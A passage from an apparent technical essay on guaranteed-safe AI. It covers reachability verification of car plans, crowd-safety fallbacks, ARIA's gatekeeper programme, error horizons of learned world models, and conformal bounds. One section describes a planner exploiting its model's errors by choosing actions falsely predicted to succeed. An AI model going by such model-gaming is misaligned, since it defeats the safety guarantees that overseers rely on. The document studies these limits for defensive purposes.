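Pek and Althoff's program could check a plan in about 36 milliseconds because it used a simple, linear model of the car. The traffic problem in the 2026 competition that Geretti and colleagues describe is harder. It uses a nonlinear car model whose state is the steering angle, heading, speed and position. A controller tries to keep the car on a reference path, which adds five more variables. The tools had to prove that the car stays on the road, hits nothing and never needs to exceed its steering or acceleration limits.

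Disturbances could change the acceleration by up to 0.3 metres per second squared and the steering rate by up to 0.02 radians per second, and they could vary in any way over time. Measurement errors were at most 2 millimetres in each position coordinate and 6 millimetres per second in speed.

| Tool | Time in seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 32 | verified, with constant disturbances |
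| CORA | 152 | verified |
| DynIbex | 573 | verified |
| Ariadne | – | does not yet support control inputs that change in steps |
| KeYmaera X | – | a software bug made the final check fail |
| PRoTECT | – | handles only polynomial equations |

JuliaReach does not support disturbances that vary over time, so it treated each one as an unknown constant, which is an easier problem. Suppose a disturbance accelerates the car at 0.3 metres per second squared for one second, then decelerates it at the same rate for the next. If the controller does not correct for this, the car returns to its original speed but is 0.3 metres ahead of where it would otherwise have been. No constant disturbance can produce that state, so an enclosure computed for constant disturbances may leave it out. JuliaReach's result therefore does not prove that the car described in the benchmark is safe.

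All of these times are too long for a car that has to check a new plan several times a second, but the tools could still verify a manoeuvre in advance. Liu and colleagues similarly computed their pedestrian predictions beforehand for a range of walking speeds and stored them in a 14-megabyte table.

### When stopping does not help

Braking works as a fallback because a stationary car or robot is usually safe and harmless. In a crush, people cannot choose to stop. *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* describes how the crowd at the Hajj carried people along against their will. Some stumbled, and those behind trampled them. Others then fell over the people on the ground. A robot that stopped in such a crowd could make people fall too.

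Bounds on position also don't capture the main danger, pressure. Gu and colleagues estimate that the groups moving together in Pamplona can weigh more than 10 tonnes. Even at a slow walking pace, a group that heavy can crush the people in front if it meets a wall, and no one in it can hold it back. Physics Today points out that the Pamplona square has side streets that can relieve the pressure, and nobody has ever reported a serious injury at the ceremony. The Love Parade disaster, which killed 21 people, happened in a narrow entrance.

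Gu and colleagues propose using the oscillation as a warning, because cameras can detect it while people are still moving by less than a body width. In Pamplona it began about half an hour before the ceremony, which would leave time to act. But it appears there every year without a disaster, so a warning based on it would cause false alarms. There is also no proof that every crush begins with it.

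A safe fallback has to start earlier, while people can still move freely. Organisers can count the people entering. In a square of 1,000 square metres, the average density reaches the measured threshold of four people per square metre when 4,000 people are inside. If 3,000 are inside and the gates admit at most five per second, the average density will stay below the threshold for at least 200 seconds. This bound is sound because it holds whatever the crowd does, and it gives staff time to close the gates.

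However, it limits only the average density. When the average in Pamplona was close to six people per square metre, some spots had nine, so the organisers would need to stop admitting people well short of 4,000. Closing the gates is a safe fallback only if the people outside have room to wait. Otherwise the crush may form at the entrance.

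## Learned world models in guaranteed-safe AI

The robots and cars in the last section used models that engineers wrote by hand, such as a maximum walking speed or a braking formula. For an AI system that runs a power grid or gives medical advice, an adequate model may be impossible to write by hand, so a machine would have to learn one from data. A proof about the system's actions then also depends on how much the learned model differs from the world and how fast the dynamics amplify that difference.

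### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed-safe AI system by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car's machinery, the road and the behaviour of other drivers, and the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules.

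The definition requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of effects. Such a model can support a sound enclosure of what the real system may do.

The framework grades each component by how much safety it would provide. World models run from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at Level 4 there is a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications have a similar scale from 0 to 7, which ends with a complete description of everything people might want. Verifiers run from 0 to 10:

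| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–5 | tests, from improvised ones to automated searches that use the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | an estimate that would become correct with unlimited computing; Level 7 also searches for likely failures |
| 8 | the same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | a proved upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
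| 10 | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A sound enclosure that contains no unsafe state reaches Level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues consider Levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. Level 7 falls short because its guarantee is only asymptotic. For example, some sampling methods move step by step through the possible outcomes. If the sampler rarely reaches the outcomes that involve accidents, its estimate of the risk can stay at zero for a very long time, and without a known rate of convergence nobody can tell whether it has run long enough.

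### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on this framework. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), by the programme's first director, describes a plan to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI system act only within limits established by a checked proof. The plan originally called for sound bounds, but version 1.1 also allowed estimates with only asymptotic guarantees if the method includes adversarial training. This corresponds to verifier Levels 7 to 9, so the programme would accept a weaker guarantee than those classified as strong in the framework paper.

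ARIA has since changed the plan much more. According to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency stopped looking for a machine-learning team because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the required abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current director, Ammann, reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for writing and checking proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists cybersecurity funding as open and several theory projects as closed.

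Ammann suggests that verification of weather, epidemic or economic models may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A proof of consistency could show that the parts of a weather model don't contradict each other, but not that its forecast is right.

### How a model's own error grows

Suppose a learned model predicts the next state with an error of at most δ, whatever the current state. Suppose also that one step of the true system multiplies the distance between two states by at most q. The old forecast error then grows by at most q at each step and the model adds at most δ, so after T steps the error is at most

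δ(1 + q + q² + … + q^(T−1)).

This is the earlier sum for rounding errors, with the model's error replacing the rounding errors. It therefore levels off if q is below 1, grows linearly if q is 1, and grows exponentially if q is above 1.

If a model has a one-step error of 0.001, as a fraction of the normal variation in the state, and the system has a Lyapunov time of one day, the error grows to the size of that variation in ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 days. If the starting state is known exactly and the model adds a new error of 0.001 at the end of each day, this takes 7.4 days, so the horizon is about a week either way. Reducing the model's error to a tenth adds 2.3 days, and reaching 30 days would require reducing it by a factor of about ten billion.

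The horizon also depends on the length of the step. If the model made an error of 0.001 every hour instead of every day, the horizon would be only 3.8 days.

A sound bound needs a δ that holds for every state the system might reach, whereas training and testing usually measure an average error. Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, proves a limit on what data alone can guarantee. Suppose that, besides the data, we know only a limit L on how fast the correct prediction can change from one state to another. At a distance d from the nearest training example, two functions that both fit the data can differ by up to 2Ld, so no learner, however large its network, can guarantee an error below Ld in the worst case. With L = 2 and a tolerance of 0.001, every state must lie within 0.0005 of a training example. Covering a cube of side 1 that finely takes at least a billion examples with three variables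 and 10¹⁸ with six.

Wang uses symmetry to address this. Suppose that rotating a scene rotates the correct prediction with it, and that the network is built so that its predictions must rotate in the same way. Wang proves that the forecast error is then identical in every orientation, over any number of steps, so a test in one orientation covers them all. In a simulation of a robot arm pushing a block, such a network's error was the same in every orientation. A network about seven times as large was competitive in the one orientation used for training, but its error measure was 211 to 1,445 times higher in the worst of the other orientations.

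However, the theorem shows only that the errors are equal, and they may still be large. It also requires the real system to have the symmetry exactly, which a robot arm with a fixed base does not.

### Horizons for learned models

If the symmetry is only approximate, the errors in two symmetric situations can drift apart. Wang proves a bound on this drift in each direction. In directions where separations grow exponentially at rate λ, an initial mismatch ε reaches order 1 after a time of about ln(1/ε)/λ. In neutral directions the drift grows at most linearly, and in contracting directions it levels off at a nonzero value. Wang also constructs a case in which the drift grows exactly as fast as the bound allows, so approximate symmetry alone cannot guarantee a horizon that grows faster than logarithmically in 1/ε.

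These theorems concern only the difference between two forecast errors, both of which could be large. For the forecast error itself, Wang relies on the shadowing lemma, which gives a horizon of about ln(W/δ)/λ, where W is the largest tolerable error. That result holds only for uniformly hyperbolic systems, so it excludes even the three-variable Lorenz equations. The sum above doesn't require uniform hyperbolicity, but its q must cover the worst stretching in any step instead of the average.

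Error bounds on a conserved quantity can remain useful over a much longer horizon than bounds on the full state. If the true system keeps some quantity constant and the model changes it by at most η per step, Wang proves that the model's error in that quantity is at most Tη after T steps. With one-day steps and η = 0.001, the error takes at least 1,000 days to reach 1, even if the rest of the state becomes unpredictable in a week.

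Another theorem makes it possible to calculate a horizon from the learned model alone. The model's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, describes how a step stretches tiny separations. The method looks for a way of measuring distance, possibly different at each state, such that no step stretches any separation by more than a factor Λ. A small error ε then stays below W for at least

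[ln(W/ε) − ½ ln κ]/ln Λ

steps, where κ allows for the difference between the new distance and the ordinary one. The purpose is the same as that of changing coordinates in the Robertson reaction, where ordinary distance made the growth look much faster than it was.

This certificate is weaker than a sound enclosure in two ways. It describes only infinitesimal errors, so it leaves out nonlinear effects. More seriously, it bounds how fast the model's own trajectories separate but gives no information about δ, so a model that wrongly predicted no change would receive an unlimited horizon.

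Wang tested the method on the cat map, which sends (x, y) to (2x + y, x + y) and keeps only the fractional parts. At every point, each step stretches one direction by a factor of 2.618 and shrinks another. For networks trained to imitate the map, the certified growth rate was 17% to 26% above the true one. With those rates, if κ is close to 1, an error of 0.001 has a certified horizon of five or six steps, while the true horizon is seven.

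On the Hénon map, where the stretching and shrinking directions vary from place to place, the certified rate was about three times the true one. For learned models of the three-variable Lorenz system and a 40-variable relative, the method gave no useful bound. It checks the Jacobian at sample states and failed here because the limit it needs on how much the Jacobian can change between those states is too loose for ordinary neural networks. Wang tried a statistical estimate as a substitute, but it gave too long a horizon in three of nine tests on such systems.

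### The 40-variable test

The 40-variable system is Lorenz-96, a ring of quantities that influence their neighbours:

x_i′ = (x_{i+1} − x_{i−2})x_{i−1} − x_i + 8.

The equations stay the same if every value moves one place around the ring. Wang trained one network with this symmetry built in and another without it on the same data, then calculated all 40 Lyapunov exponents of each. These exponents are measurements without a guarantee, because the certificate had failed for this system.

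The symmetric network's exponents matched the true ones with an R² of 0.98 to 0.99 (1 would be perfect). The ordinary network's R² was negative, which means that using the true average for every exponent would have been more accurate. The ordinary network's largest exponent was about three times too high. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier states, also failed. With up to 28 variables, all three networks had done about equally well.

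In a follow-up test, both feedforward networks predicted the next state with a relative squared error of about 10⁻⁵. A model can therefore predict one step very accurately and still be badly wrong about how fast small errors grow. The ordinary network overestimated this growth, whereas some learned weather models underestimate it.

Wang then used the exponents to decide when a forecaster with a limited number of measurements should take the next one. With the symmetric network's exponent, the forecast error exceeded its limit in a median of 10% of steps. With the ordinary network's exponent, the forecaster measured too often and ran out of measurements, and the error exceeded the limit in 63%. Correcting that exponent with measured data removed most of the difference, so symmetry avoided a calibration step but was not the only solution.

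### The audit of public models

Wang also examined three public families of learned models. TD-MPC2 agents plan their movements in simulated control tasks, LeWM learns from images of a robot pushing an object, and V-JEPA 2-AC, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, predicts how a robot's camera view will change. None has the symmetry that the theorems require. Wang calculated a horizon from each model's largest exponent and compared it with the measured time until the relative forecast error passed 0.2.

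| Model | Largest exponent | Comparison with measured error |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, 84 cases | positive in 42 cases | in 11 of the 42, the two horizons agreed to within a factor of 1.5 |
| LeWM | about zero | no calculated horizon; the error passed the threshold within two steps |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 0.18 per step | calculated horizon of nine steps; the error was too large after one |

On 40 recorded episodes with a real robot, V-JEPA 2-AC's typical error was 0.63 after one step. The initial error δ was so large that its growth rate hardly mattered, and a horizon calculated from that rate alone would have been wrong. The model can still be useful for ranking possible actions.

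Wang finds that measured and calculated horizons agree better in the 15 TD-MPC2 cases with a measured horizon of at least five steps, where the median ratio of measured to calculated horizon was 0.94. But Wang chose this grouping after seeing the results, and picking cases with long measured horizons by itself raises the ratio.

The formula for the calculated horizon, ln(1/0.2)/λ, is also a problem. It gives the time an error takes to grow fivefold, which is the time to reach 0.2 only if the error starts at 0.04. A stricter threshold should shorten the horizon, but the formula makes it longer. Some of the agreement at 0.2 may therefore be coincidence.

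Larger models were not consistently better. Across versions of TD-MPC2 with 1 million to 317 million parameters, the exponent for the same walking task changed sign several times, although Wang had only one model of each size. No one has shown that using these horizons prevents accidents. Wang tested whether they could be used to schedule a controller's measurements so that it took a new one before drifting into an unsafe region. The result was inconclusive because the controller failed equally often however frequently it measured.

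### Rough models over short times

A common objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that a proof applies to symbols, not the physical world, so it can at best guarantee something about a crude model over a short time. For example, engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered faults in the code, not the descent through the atmosphere. The most serious threats from AI involve human bodies and minds, which are far harder to model than a spacecraft. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting state in enough detail.

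Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, including the argument that chaos makes accurate world models impossible. One of their replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least 0.999ⁿ. This lower bound is 99.3% for seven steps and 37% for a thousand.

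The 0.001 here is the probability that the model is wrong, not the size of its error. A learned model of a chaotic system is slightly wrong at nearly every step, so the formula applies only if the model predicts a range that contains the next state 99.9% of the time. Those ranges then widen at a rate set by the system's dynamics. Including this uncertainty keeps the guarantee valid but does not lengthen the time horizon. The same is true of their suggestion to model human behaviour as a set of possible actions and have the verifier cover them all, as a robot does with pedestrians.

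They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this ability would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. I find this unconvincing as a reply to the problem of long time horizons.

The argument does not account for feedback. A driver who reacts to traffic can reliably cross a city without forecasting it. A dangerous system also needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong.

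Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI correctly point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. However, explicit assumptions can still be too weak to determine whether a system is safe.

A better approach is to choose narrower questions. We cannot currently predict what an unknown virus would do to a human body, but a DNA synthesiser could be built to reject every sequence on a list of known pathogens, and proving that it always does so requires no model of the body. Dalrymple and colleagues give this kind of example, as well as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in a permitted location. Chaos does not limit these guarantees because they concern a machine's logic, but the hardware must still behave as the proof assumes.

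This answer does not resolve the objection for the broader proposals in the same paper. One is an AI system that would keep the risk of harmful use below a set bound for any DNA sequence, including new sequences that are not on any list. Another is an AI system that would design geoengineering measures that verifiably stabilise the climate.

### What AI-written proofs change

Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. Under Ammann's programme, AI systems would therefore search for certificates, and a small, trusted program would check them. Nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof, just as nobody has to trust the solver whose output Qian and Platzer's checker examines.

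Ammann points out that verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The effort of writing proofs for such software has grown steeply with the size of the system, but AI could change that and make verification much easier.

Many of the obstacles in earlier sections arise partly because proofs are hard to find. General solvers struggled with the Robertson reaction because they lacked a few lines of algebra that bound the concentrations. An AI prover could look for such arguments in each new system. It could also propose barrier certificates and auxiliary functions, or find coordinates in which a stiff system's contraction is evident. If it writes the required inequality as a sum of squares, the checker only has to multiply out the polynomials. Proofs that take less computation would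 also help machines that must verify a new plan in every cycle.

Better provers do not change how far the true trajectories spread, and every sound enclosure must be at least as wide as that spread. A better prover can remove overestimation, but beyond that, a longer horizon requires a more accurate model, a better measurement or a different question. In the example with a Lyapunov time of one day, the horizon would still be about a week with a perfect prover.

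When proofs are easy to produce, the remaining assumptions matter more, because a checker will accept a correct proof about a wrong world model. Ammann notes that trust then rests mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine carefully.

### Guarantees from past errors

Conformal prediction provides a probabilistic guarantee without any knowledge of the dynamics. Suppose an engineer compares 99 forecasts with what happened and sorts the errors by size. If the next forecast comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The engineer can therefore use the 95th smallest of the 99 errors as a margin, and the next error has at least a 95% chance of falling within it. This holds even if the model is poor, though the margin will then be wide. In a chaotic system, the margin also widens with the length of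 the forecast, so the method does not remove the limit on how far ahead a forecast is useful.

It can still estimate that horizon well. On the 40-variable system, Wang found that a conformal estimate from ten test runs was typically off by a factor of about 1.20, compared with 1.26 for the estimate from the symmetric network's exponents. Unlike the exponents, the conformal method needed observations of the true system. Ten runs also cannot support a guarantee stronger than 10 in 11, or 91%.

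The guarantee fails if the new case does not resemble the old ones, and an AI system's own actions can cause that mismatch. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people who drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. A safety record from the early years would be too optimistic. They argue that developers should assume such shifts will happen, because powerful AI will create new situations.

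A planner can also break the guarantee by choosing among plans. Suppose a 95% bound holds for plans picked at random, and the planner compares 1,000 of them. About 50 will have errors beyond the bound. If the model's errors make some of these look especially good, the planner will tend to pick one. A bound that covers all 1,000 plans together with 95% probability would allow each plan a failure rate of only 0.005%, and establishing that rate without further assumptions takes about 20,000 calibration runs.

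In Wang's robot arm experiment, the model located the block to within about a centimetre, yet in a diagnostic test the planner never completed the task, however far ahead it planned. Wang attributes this to the planner's search finding actions for which the model wrongly predicted success.

A sound bound covers every allowed action, so the planner's choice cannot invalidate it. But for a learned model, the bound requires a δ that holds for every state and action. If engineers estimate δ from past data, the planner's choice can again invalidate the bound. A monitor that compares predictions with new observations can detect that the model has stopped working. In one of Wang's simulations, such a monitor detected every episode in which a running robot's motors had stopped responding, typically within two or three steps. But it can detect a failure only after the predictions have begun to fail,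 so the system must still have a safe fallback at that moment.
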